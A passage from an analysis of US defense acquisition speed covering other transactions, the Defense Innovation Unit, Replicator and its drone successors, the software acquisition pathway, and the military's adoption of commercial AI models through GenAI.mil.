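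The same act may also make OTs less necessary. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* explains that the act exempts nontraditional contractors from submitting certified pricing data and from federal rules on allowable costs. A company that once insisted on an OT to avoid those requirements now has less reason to refuse a standard contract.

### Where the money goes

DoD committed $1.8 billion through other transactions for prototypes and production in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of the money pays for prototypes.

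| Fiscal year | Prototype OTs | Production OTs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2022 | $10.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $14.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.1 billion | $2.0 billion |

The 2021 figure includes $3.4 billion that the Army spent on the COVID-19 response. Excluding that money, spending on prototypes grew by about a third over the period.

The small sums in the last column may understate how many prototypes reached production, because DoD often switches to a standard contract at that stage. DoD does not know how often this happens. For fiscal 2023 it reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTs, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts and most of the others were OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their data request. DoD has agreed to set up a proper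 tracking system, but for now neither it nor Congress can say what share of more than $56 billion in prototype spending over four years led to fielded equipment.

About half the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies and universities organized around a field such as missiles or space. A management firm, usually a nonprofit, sends DoD's requests to the members and passes on the money. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 of the 2,431 relevant federal records named the management firm instead of the company doing the work. A journalist or congressional aide looking up who was building a surveillance tool might therefore find only the management firm's name.

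New companies also get less of this money than the law's conditions suggest. About 94 percent of it went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor played a significant part, but that contractor might supply one component to a much larger firm. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received about $8.2 billion directly over the four years.

### Why most weapons return to standard contracts

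GAO also examined 18 Army and Space Force weapon programs that had used prototype OTs. Ten had moved to standard contracts or planned to, usually after more development and testing. Two planned to go straight from prototype to production, and two satellite programs planned to use only prototype OTs. The other four had not decided on an approach, and the Army had canceled one of them, a long-range howitzer.

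Some of the ten had no choice, since their prototypes were not ready to produce. In other cases officials wanted back the protections of a standard contract, which makes it easier to bring in auditors and see what a contractor's work costs. One official who had signed a production OT thought the government would have paid less under a standard contract. Some Army officials wanted to stay with OTs for production, but their leaders told them the programs were too expensive.

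Returning to standard rules seems to add little time. Officials on one program said the extra requirements added as much as three months. It therefore seems sensible to use a flexible agreement while nobody is sure what will work, then control costs more closely once large orders begin, as programs usually do.

Officials gave GAO several estimates of how much time OTs save. One program saved more than three months by reviewing proposals in person instead of on paper. Army officials said internal approvals took at least two months less. Another official said companies' proposals took one to two months to arrive, compared with three to six under a standard contract. These estimates are recollections from people who chose to use OTs, and nobody made the same purchase both ways to compare. In GAO's sample, awarding an OT took between about one and 16 months. DoD's guide calls it a myth that OTs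 are always faster, since negotiating every term from scratch can take longer than accepting standard ones.

A quick award is also a poor predictor of how a project will end. The Army signed three OTs in 2018 and 2019 for a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones, and fielded the first vehicles in 2021. The howitzer had an OT too, but its gun could not withstand repeated firing. The Army's augmented-reality headset had a production OT worth up to $21.9 billion, and most of the headsets are now going into storage. DoD signed a prototype OT in 2018 for a computer system to support background checks and planned to deploy it fully in 2019. Several delays followed, and as of 2025 GAO's reviews had not found a reliable schedule for the system.

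### The Defense Innovation Unit

DIU's prototype awards in fiscal 2024 were worth $403.8 million, only about 2.5 percent of what DoD committed through prototype OTs that year. But its methods have spread well beyond the projects it funds, and in his 2025 software memo, Hegseth told the rest of DoD to copy them.

Ash Carter, then defense secretary, founded the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in April 2015, mainly to build relationships with technology companies that did not sell to the military. In 2016 it began running its own competitions for prototypes. By 2023 its leaders had concluded that this was not enough. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes their new strategy, "DIU 3.0", as concentrating on the military's most serious gaps and getting solutions into wide use. DIU also began reporting directly to the defense secretary in 2023. Congress raised the funding of DIU and its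 components from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024, including $589 million for a new account to help field products.

DIU's place in the department has since changed again. In January 2026, DIU's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces New Director, Designation as Defense Field Activity* (2026) reported that Hegseth had given the unit a more permanent legal status, in a group of innovation offices led by DoD's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The new director, Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs partner, cut seven technology portfolios to three, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026). AI no longer has its own portfolio and is now part of all the others.

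In October West took leave to run DoD's office for uncrewed systems, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Michael had told Congress in May that DIU was under his leadership, but an official later said that Metz would report directly to Hegseth (Vincent 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). DIU prototypes usually take one to two years, so a project that began in early 2025 could by now have had four directors, two of them acting.

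### From problem statement to award

DIU calls its competition a commercial solutions opening. Suppose the Air Force commander in the Pacific had taken the request for a launcher-finding drone to DIU. DIU's staff would first work with the commander's staff to define the problem and check whether commercial companies might be able to solve it. DIU sets no time limit for this stage.

DIU would then publish a short description of the problem, perhaps "find mobile missile launchers after a drone loses its link", without specifying the aircraft's size, speed or sensors. Companies would have about ten days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU would invite the most promising companies to pitch their ideas, ask the best of those for full proposals, and negotiate agreements with one or more. The pitches, proposals and negotiations are supposed to take 60 to 90 days.

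The short first application attracts companies that would not write a long one, and the loose description lets officials choose among approaches they had not thought of. In one project, DIU wanted to connect government and commercial satellite networks so that messages could still get through if part of the system failed. It received 132 proposals and had signed nine agreements by the end of fiscal 2023.

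DIU rarely meets its target. GAO found that 85 percent of its awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172. Awards may have been getting slower. *DIU Reports 31% Rise in Awarded Prototype Other Transaction Contracts* (Edwards, 2022) gave an average of 137 days for fiscal 2021, and two years later *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (Edwards, 2024) gave 197. The number of proposals rose by more than half between those years, which may partly explain the slowdown. DIU studied the causes and decided to keep the target as an ideal, though it did not expect to reach it soon.

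Missing the target adds relatively little delay. If DIU had signed every agreement in 90 days instead of 172, the hypothetical drone's prototype might have flown 12 weeks earlier, but the Air Force would still have needed to find production money, which took 25 months in that example.

### What became of the prototypes

DIU counts a "transition" when a prototype succeeds and leads to a production or service contract with a government office. It had recorded 52 by the end of fiscal 2022, with a combined contract ceiling of $4.9 billion (DIU 2023). Nine involved AI products, with a combined ceiling of about $900 million. Later figures come from DIU's annual reports and from *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025), the testimony of Doug Beck, then DIU's director.

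| Fiscal year | Prototype awards | Transitions | Cumulative transition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72 | 8 | 41% |
| 2022 | 81 | 17 | 47% |
| 2023 | 90 | 10 | 51% |
| 2024 | 81 | 13 | 56% |

The fall from 17 to 10 is weak evidence of decline. DIU said in Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024) that the yearly number depends on how long prototypes take and whether a military partner has funds ready. Most prototypes that finish in a given year began one or two years earlier, so that year's total reflects older decisions. West gave no new count when testifying in May 2026.

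The cumulative rate of 56 percent covers projects with at least one completed prototype. Several companies often build prototypes for the same project, so the rate overstates the chance that a company with a DIU award will win a production contract. By the end of fiscal 2023, DIU had made 450 prototype awards, of which 62, or about 14 percent, had led to production. That figure understates the chance because many of the 450 were still under way.

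A contract ceiling is the most that the government may spend, and actual orders can be far smaller. The Army's headset contract had a ceiling of $21.9 billion, but by April 2025 the Army had committed only about $1.4 billion.

DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report* counts some products as transitioned when they are listed in a federal catalog from which government offices can buy, even if no office has ordered them. Two of that year's ten transitions were small drones added to the catalog, according to Defense Daily. A listing makes a later purchase easier but does not require one. A stricter test is whether a product joined a program of record, as happened in 16 of the first 52 transitions.

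DIU's largest success by contract value as of 2024 was also slow to reach production. The Navy wanted a small underwater vehicle to search the seabed for mines, and two companies finished successful prototypes in 2019. In 2023 the Navy awarded one of them, now part of the shipbuilder HII, a production contract worth up to $347.8 million. The four years between prototype and contract were much longer than the time DIU allows for building a prototype.

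Projects have moved faster when money was ready. DIU says an AI camera system that identifies aircraft over Washington reached users several years early because a special fund paid $16.8 million to speed up its purchase. Beck said $15 million from DIU's new fielding account helped the Army go from an idea to the first fielding of a small surveillance drone in six months, which he compared with two to five years for the middle tier of acquisition. But according to his footnotes, the Army approved the requirement in June 2023 and announced its chosen suppliers in September 2024, so the six months probably started well after the Army knew what it wanted. The example still suggests that flexible funding may save more time than flexible contracting.

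### Do the awards cause later success?

The number of transitions cannot show whether DIU caused them, because DIU selects promising companies, some of which might have won military contracts without its help. The strongest evidence on this question comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), in which Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong studied a different program, the Air Force's small research awards to small firms.

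In the program's conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In its newer "open topics", companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Evaluators scored the applications, and those above a cutoff received awards. The economists used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares companies that scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. These companies should otherwise be much alike, so any large difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the award.

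Winning an open-topic award made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win military contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional award had neither effect and mainly made a company more likely to win further small-business awards, so the program tended to keep paying firms that were good at applying to it.

This evidence supports DIU's practice of describing a problem and letting companies propose solutions, although DIU makes larger awards and works more closely with military users. It is also stronger than any transition count because the losing companies show what might have happened without the award. But Howell and colleagues measured contracts and investment, and a company can get both even if no soldier uses its product.

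### Time to award and time to use

Under its earlier strategy, DIU had five performance goals, but only two had numerical targets and deadlines: signing an agreement within 60 to 90 days and finishing a prototype within 12 to 24 months. Neither goal covered what happened after the prototype was finished. The 3.0 strategy was supposed to shift the emphasis to wide use by the military, and DIU planned to set measurable goals for this by February 2024, but it still had none in September 2024. GAO made six recommendations in early 2025. DIU accepted them, but GAO still lists all six as open. DIU said its fiscal 2026 assessment would include targets.

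West agreed that DIU should measure more than contracting speed. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026), he called delivery to troops "the only measure of transition that matters". Two months later he told DefenseScoop that DIU would publish scorecards online. He said contracting speed had always been one of DIU's measures, but that it needed to add others, such as fielded capabilities and lower costs.

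He also told Congress that fast contracts were not enough. New suppliers get stuck waiting for an authority to operate, access to classified facilities and somewhere to test. DIU has started to work on some of these delays. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reported a plan in September to help start-ups get clearances sooner.

In July 2026 DIU offered $100 million in prizes for uncrewed boats that can launch attack drones, but reports differ on what was due within 120 days. *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Smith, 2026) reported a target of sending the boats to forward units in that time. *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones* (Peck, 2026) reported that they had to be ready to test by then. A new vessel could take years to go from a first test to regular use.

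The military can also begin using software earlier than the records suggest. One DIU project, Harmonious Rook, uses AI and commercial data to detect deliberate interference with GPS. When its four prototype agreements were ending in November 2024, three of the prototypes were already supporting operations in several organizations, according to officials. DIU would not count them as transitions until a production or service contract followed. A congressional committee that waited for such a contract before asking questions would therefore have begun after the software was in use.

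## What Replicator delivered in two years

DIU also coordinated Replicator, DoD's best-known attempt to turn a few prototypes into large numbers of systems in use. Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023 and promised "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. An attritable system is a drone or other uncrewed vehicle cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Taken literally, that meant at least 2,000 by August 2025, but the military seems to have received only hundreds by that summer.

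Hicks wanted the drones to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) explains that an enemy can cripple a small fleet by sinking a few expensive ships, but would have to find and destroy many cheap drones. The enemy might also spend more on each shot than the drone is worth, for example by firing a million-dollar missile at a $100,000 drone.

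### From announcement to first delivery

Hicks's staff began planning in June 2023 and for a while called the project "The Thing". That summer, senior officials across DoD agreed to a charter for a steering group that would work on one military problem at a time, in 18-month sprints. The charter did not mention drones or the name Replicator. Hicks had seen officials weaken or delay other leaders' plans. She and Sherman write that she wanted to announce this one before anyone could do the same to it. The service secretaries' offices received the full announcement speech the evening before she gave it.

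The steering group first met a month later, under Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Regional commands sent in their needs, the services nominated systems to meet them, and Hicks approved the first selection in December 2023. These steps took less than four months, instead of the usual one to two years. DoD announced the selection in May 2024, and the first systems reached units a few weeks later. Hicks approved a second selection that summer, and DoD announced it in November.

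Much of the time Replicator saved early on came from getting approvals in parallel instead of one after another. Suppose a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service each need four weeks to confirm that a drone meets an approved need. Passing a memo from office to office would take 12 weeks. Hicks's team put the officials on a secure call together and settled the question there. Meanwhile, other staff checked how many drones each factory could build, which existing contracts DoD could use, and where the money might come from.

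Senior attention kept Replicator going. DIU's staff dealt with problems between offices, a working group met about once a month, and Hicks received written updates every week. Hicks and Sherman describe the ordinary process as one in which many offices can stop a program but none can approve it alone. An office that reports to the deputy secretary every quarter finds it harder to leave a request unanswered.

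This is good evidence that some delay comes from documents waiting to be reviewed, and that DoD can remove it while still consulting everyone. But the officials had less time to look for problems and had to raise them in front of very senior people. The nine months from announcement to first delivery also do not include the years companies had already spent developing the drones. Replicator mostly sped up buying, because its planners had looked for systems that were ready or nearly ready.

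### A billion dollars without a budget line

Hicks announced Replicator a month before fiscal 2024 began, long after DoD had sent Congress its budget request for that year. Senate appropriators had just warned that letting DoD start programs freely between budgets "would undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress". Her team therefore planned to use money already in the services' accounts, ask Congress to move more, and include the rest in the 2025 request. The team expected to need about $500 million in each of the two years.

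In February 2024, DoD sent Congress a classified spending plan. Around the same time, it asked to take money from programs that were spending more slowly than planned. The Congressional Research Service puts the request at $300 million. Four committees would normally have reviewed it, but Senate appropriators shortened the process by canceling the money in the accounts DoD had offered and adding it to the overdue 2024 budget, which passed in March. Congress acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, spread over budget lines it did not identify. Hicks and Sherman write that the true total was higher, and that naming the lines would have revealed which kinds of drones DoD was buying.

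DoD requested $500 million for Replicator's second year, fiscal 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year. Hicks and Sherman think a $500 million item in the July 2025 reconciliation law, which is separate from the annual spending bills, covered that request. If they are right, up to half of Replicator's money arrived less than two months before its final deadline. Senator Wicker wrote in April 2025 that the initiative had spent $500 million so far, which fits this timing.

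### On track, or well short?

Hicks and Sherman defend their own program, but they admit that they have had only public information about it since January 2025. Their account and the less favorable ones mostly describe the program at different dates.

| Account | Date | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks, in her last major speech in office | January 2025 | On track to meet the goal |
| Hegseth, in testimony to Congress | 2025 | "Enormous strides" toward fielding thousands |
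| A former DIU military official | August 2025 | Hundreds delivered by June, thousands more on contract |
| Congressional Research Service | September 2025 | Only hundreds fielded by that summer |
| Hicks and Sherman | June 2026 | The goal may have been met since the deadline |
| Steckler | August 2026 | Only hundreds by the deadline, mostly Switchblades |

None of these sources reports thousands of deliveries by August 2025. Hegseth praised progress toward the goal while asking for money to buy more. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that another office had taken over the work, and it also cited delays. Replicator therefore almost certainly missed its deadline.

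The evidence for the size of the shortfall is weaker than the number of reports suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes the figure of "hundreds" to one former defense official, who may be the former DIU official in the table. Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, mainly about what went wrong. The initiative may have met its goal late if the thousands on contract arrived over the following year, but no public count shows whether they did.

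DoD withheld the full list of systems, the spending plan and details of how it would use the drones, to keep this information from China and Russia. It has confirmed four aircraft: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had contracts, but DoD had identified only some of them. Members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information. Hicks and Sherman say DIU gave several dozen briefings on Capitol Hill, though those with access to the classified details could not discuss them openly.

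The secrecy also gave outsiders less time to examine a weapon before it was delivered. The public knew from the start that DoD wanted thousands of drones, but did not learn until May 2024 what Hicks had chosen in December 2023. Anyone who wanted to object to a particular weapon then had only a few weeks before the first deliveries. The Switchblade was already familiar from Ukraine, but a less familiar weapon could have reached units before outsiders understood what it did.

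### Why deliveries fell behind

Steckler's interviewees blamed the choice of systems. A committee of the services picked the Switchblade, which costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine, where most attritable drones cost less than $1,000. The interviewees thought some of the officers who made such choices may have lacked the technical knowledge to make them. But a small Ukrainian quadcopter could not cross the distances of a Pacific war, so it is harsh to judge the selected drones by its price. The Congressional Research Service asks whether even the selected drones could fly far enough.

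The Switchblade's price alone cannot explain the shortfall. $500 million would buy 5,000 Switchblades at $100,000 each. Replicator could not have bought that many because it also paid for boats, testing and software, but the calculation suggests that DoD had enough money for more than hundreds of drones.

Contracting may also have slowed Replicator, though insiders disagree about this. Because the money came from the services, they insisted on using their existing contracts. Hicks and Sherman present these contracts as a way to buy quickly, while Steckler's interviewees thought that newer kinds of agreement would have been faster. Both could be right, because an existing contract lets an office place its first order sooner but ties it to a supplier and terms that it chose for another purpose. The split management of the Switchblade added to the inefficiency.

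Hicks and Sherman concede that the American drone industry was immature, partly because the Chinese company DJI dominated the commercial market. DoD's suppliers cannot use Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer quoted by Steckler said building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". Approving orders quickly does not create new suppliers of components such as batteries. If thousands of drones were on contract in June 2025 and only hundreds had arrived, slow production is a likely cause, along with late funding.

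Command software may have added to the difficulty. Drones from several manufacturers need common software to share information and work together. Seven companies are providing software for this, but Hicks did not approve the selection that emphasized it until the summer of 2024, about a year before the deadline. Factories could still ship drones if the software was late, but a unit could end up with several kinds that each needed a separate operator and controller.

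Some of these weaknesses came from the same choices that saved time. Hicks avoided a long fight over a new budget line by using the services' money, which gave the services control over contracts. She got drones to units within nine months by choosing existing products, but the American ones were expensive. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's schedule except in very limited circumstances, outside the normal rules. He was right about the full goal, but not about the first deliveries.

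### Why LUCAS went faster

The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in less than a year, which at first seems to show what Replicator should have done. SpektreWorks won the contract in the summer of 2025, and by 23 November its drones were on the tarmac at a base in the Middle East.

SpektreWorks had some advantages that would be hard to repeat across a large program. It copied Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia had already used in large numbers in Ukraine, so its engineers knew the basic design worked. DoD was buying one model from one small company and did not need to connect it to boats or other firms' aircraft. The contract came through a program set up in 2022 to speed up purchases of new technology, so LUCAS did not have to wait for its own budget line. US forces in the Middle East also had an immediate use for it. Steckler thinks DoD should give more work to small specialized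 firms like SpektreWorks.

A $30 million contract can buy thousands of drones only if they are very cheap. It would buy 300 at the Switchblade's price, or 900 at a third of that price. LUCAS is therefore strong evidence that DoD can get a simple, proven design into combat within a year, but much weaker evidence that it can mass-produce drones, which is where Replicator fell behind.

### The successors and their $54.6 billion request

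In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered Replicator 2, a second part of the program meant to protect important bases against small drones. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its money to a new counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's order, whereas Replicator 1 had delivered drones within nine months of its launch. The change of administration and the missing 2025 budget probably both slowed Replicator 2.

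The original drone work went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new office under Special Operations Command. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, DoD requested $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) confirms the total from DoD's budget documents. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget request, and DoD wanted Congress to provide the other $53.6 billion through another reconciliation bill.

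The percentage makes the growth look larger than it is. An official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would cover all of DoD's uncrewed efforts, including purchases, training and maintenance, whereas the 2026 figure paid for one small office. Even so, the request is more than 50 times what Hicks planned to spend on Replicator 1. According to DefenseScoop, the budget documents link $39.2 billion of the spending on uncrewed systems to Drone Dominance, Hegseth's program to build up American drone production and buy in bulk over several years. The program followed a memo he issued in July 2025.

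Congress had provided none of the $53.6 billion by early September. The House passed a defense authorization bill with the $1 billion that DoD wanted in the regular budget, and the Senate Armed Services Committee and House appropriators supported the same amount in their bills. At that level, the group would get less than 2 percent of its request, though more than four times its 2026 budget. The Senate committee would also withhold some of the group's money until DoD submitted reports that earlier laws required.

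Several lawmakers who control the regular budget dislike the reconciliation plan. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more money for drones but wrote that one-time funding would not be enough. Its draft bill moves nearly $69 billion that DoD had requested as one-time money into the annual budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That sum also covers other priorities, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, so it does not amount to approval of the drone request.

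The choice of bill also affects how closely Congress can monitor the spending. In the 2025 reconciliation law, Congress funded some broad purposes without the usual explanation of how much should go to each budget line. If it funded drones the same way, it would be approving a far larger program than Replicator with less say over what DoD bought.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger organization, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, partly because acquisition has not kept up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. The command is due to start in late 2027, but Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its start-up money also depends on the reconciliation bill, which may not pass.

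### More drones or more autonomy

All these programs describe their drones as autonomous, but the number of drones a military owns is poor evidence of what they can do without people. A pilot may steer a drone for its whole flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. A more advanced drone might find and identify targets itself. In a swarm, many drones would coordinate their movements with little human direction.

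Most of the progress so far is in the simpler functions. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. According to a CSIS estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, though the strikes are still imprecise. American weapons have used similar methods for decades, and the main change is that the methods are now cheap enough for a disposable drone. Every system still needs at least one pilot. In January 2026, the head of the company that makes the modules called claims about swarming "overstated". According to a commentary in Defense One (2026), the US military also has no established doctrine for fighting with swarms.

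The difference matters for coercion because pilots can refuse orders. A government that wanted to fly 3,000 drones over a city at once would need 3,000 pilots if each drone needed its own, but only 100 if software let one person direct 30 drones. It could choose those 100 for their loyalty. Buying another thousand piloted drones would add firepower but also require more people to cooperate. The software in Replicator's second selection could therefore matter more to the time buffer than the number of drones delivered. DoD has disclosed little about what that software can do.

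## How quickly software and AI models reach military users

The production problems that held back Replicator hardly affect software. DoD pays developers to write some of its software and buys the rest as existing commercial products. Custom programs can still take many years, as OCX did. Commercial AI models spread through DoD much faster in 2026, although some took months to get from an announcement to a military network.

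### How the software acquisition pathway works

Congress approved the software acquisition pathway in 2019 because of long delays in software-heavy programs such as the F-35 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge*. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets out the detailed rules, which cover custom software whether it runs on ordinary computers or inside a weapon. Programs on the pathway were exempt from the joint requirements system even before Hegseth abolished it.

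In the planning phase, the organization that wants the software drafts a capability needs statement, a short document that lists users' needs in order of priority and leaves the detailed features for later. A program with an up-to-date requirements document can use that instead, according to *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains DoD's buyers.

The organization and the program manager also write a user agreement, which commits some future users to trying early versions and commenting on them. It also settles who decides which features come first and when a release is ready for real operations. Without one, developers might wait weeks for a busy pilot to look at a new screen, or for several offices to agree on a small change. The execution phase can begin once a senior official has checked both documents, along with an acquisition strategy, a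 test strategy and a cost estimate.

Developers then build a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try and criticize. If it is good enough for operations, it goes into use. If not, the developers expand it into what DoD calls a minimum viable capability release. Either way, the program must complete operational testing and give users a working version within a year of first committing money to the new software. Further releases must follow at least once a year. Users also assess every year whether the improvements were worth the cost.

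Suppose an intelligence unit asks in January 2027 for a program that sorts satellite photographs by what they show. If the program office plans for eight months and commits its first development money in September, the unit should have a working version by September 2028. The unit would have waited 20 months even though the office met its one-year deadline, because the deadline runs from the date the money is committed.

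Software inside a weapon follows a different schedule. Developers of the hypothetical Air Force drone's software would have to deliver a version to a realistic test setting every year, but the squadron would start receiving yearly releases only after the Air Force had accepted the aircraft.

Congress also gets less information about programs on the software pathway. In May 2025, the Air Force had to notify Congress that the unit cost of a new radar for the B-52 bomber had risen by more than 15 percent, according to GAO. The notification rule applies to major defense acquisition programs, and a program on the software pathway never counts as one, however much it costs. Software programs send data to the under secretary's office twice a year, but the office is supposed to use the data to judge the pathway, not to oversee each program. Congress still votes on the money, but it may get less warning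 if an expensive surveillance program goes wrong.

### Few big weapon programs use the pathway

The pathway was optional until 6 March 2025, when Hegseth made it the preferred route for software and blamed DoD's "hardware-centric" habits for past failures. A defense official said the order applied to programs entering the planning phase or at a natural point to change pathways, so not every existing program had to switch, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Hegseth Wants to Accelerate DOD Software Acquisition*.

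Hardly any of the costliest weapon programs have switched to the pathway so far. In 2024, GAO found that one of 53 software-heavy programs was using it, and that program later left. GAO found none in 2025 and three in 2026. One of the three is the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, which uses the pathway for extra features while its manufacturers write the main software under the middle tier. The others are FORGE, the ground software for missile-warning satellites, and a new generation of military GPS receivers. Both moved to the pathway only after their five-year middle-tier efforts had expired, so it gave them a second chance to deliver.

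Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapon buying, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programs gave various reasons for not using the pathway. Some thought it did not apply to them. Others left the software to a contractor and had little insight into it. Many felt they had nobody with the right skills, and Oakley doubted that staff would "magically know" how to manage this kind of work.

The staffing problem has since worsened. Between January and June 2025, DoD approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for a program that paid them to resign. One weapon program lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Hegseth made the pathway the preferred choice just as many offices were losing people who might have learned to use it.

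In GAO's 2026 review, 48 programs outside the pathway reported using modern methods, down from 55 a year earlier. But fewer than half of all programs using modern methods, on or off the pathway, use a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together daily. In 2018 an advisory board told DoD that the board's other software recommendations depended on having one. Some programs also use the terms of modern software development without fully following its practices. The Air Force cut five of 25 planned features from the B-52 radar to control its cost and schedule, then called what remained a minimum viable product. GAO objected that cutting features after awarding the contract does not produce one.

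GAO's count covers only the costliest weapons, whose software often has to wait for hardware, and smaller software programs may use the pathway more. Programs can also move quickly without it. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's replacement for the software that watches North American airspace, hired start-ups directly through small-business contracts. He warned that this takes contracting officers who understand unfamiliar rules, so even his approach depends on scarce staff.

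### Getting permission to run on a network

A finished program still needs an authority to operate, which a security official grants for a particular network after examining the software and deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another network may have a different official, who may want to repeat the examination. A large update can also require another review. If developers finished a new version every month and each approval took two months, users would always be at least two months behind, and the official would have a growing backlog of versions to examine.

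DoD has tried to reduce this delay in two ways. Under a continuous authority to operate, the official approves the developers' tools, automatic security tests and monitoring, and later versions that pass the tests can go into use without separate approval. Under the 2020 rules, software programs must prepare for this where practical. The second way is reciprocity, in which one office accepts an approval another has already given. In January 2026 Hegseth listed these authorizations among the "blockers" that DoD must eliminate, and told its Chief Digital and AI Office to make reciprocity faster. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

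It is unclear how much time these measures have saved. Owen West of DIU testified in May 2026 that new suppliers were still getting stuck at this stage. Some of the delay begins long before the official sees the software. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs in GAO's review had completed, or planned to complete, recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another pathway. Weaknesses are harder to fix when developers find them late. Faster approval would not remove the work of fixing them, though a less careful official might let them through.

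### GenAI.mil and its 1.7 million users

Commercial AI models need little of this development work, because the companies have already built them for other customers. In 2025 DoD signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the only model available at first.

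When the Pentagon launched AI access for its military and civilian workers, a message suddenly appeared on staff screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, until a memo from Hegseth explained it. He told everyone in the department to start using AI immediately.

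They did so quickly, by DoD's count.

| Date | Reported use |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 AI users in DoD |
| Early February 2026 | More than 1 million people on GenAI.mil |
| April 2026 | More than 1.2 million |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Late June 2026 | More than 1.6 million |
| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million |

The December figure comes from Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, whom DefenseScoop (2026) quoted in June. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports the February milestone. DoD has about three million military and civilian staff, so well over half had tried the service within nine months.

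The Department of War described its June figure as the number of people who "have used" GenAI.mil, which would include someone who asked one question in December and never came back. It also said that they had written "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. If that means between 20 and 100 million, the average user wrote between about 12 and 62 prompts, or at most two or three a week. Many joined partway through, and some surely use the service every day, but the average suggests that most had not yet reorganized their work around it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between making a tool available and changing how people work.

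The department also said AI had cut many tasks "from months to days", but it gave no comparison with offices that did the same tasks without AI. Most of the work seems to be routine. An OpenAI source told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models could help with documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting.

### Measuring the lag from public release

DoD added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. The dates for the main commercial models roughly indicate how far the military has lagged behind the public.

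| Model family | First public release | Milestone in military access | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | March 2023 | November 2024, agreement to put it on classified networks | 20 months |
| Gemini | December 2023 | December 2025, GenAI.mil | 24 months |
| Grok | November 2023 | August 2026, GenAI.mil | 33 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | August 2026, GenAI.mil | 45 months |

These gaps overstate how long the military waited for a useful model. The 2022 version of ChatGPT was much weaker than the one staff received in 2026, and few offices could have relied on it. Some staff had also used AI through smaller military systems, since DoD already had 80,000 AI users in December.

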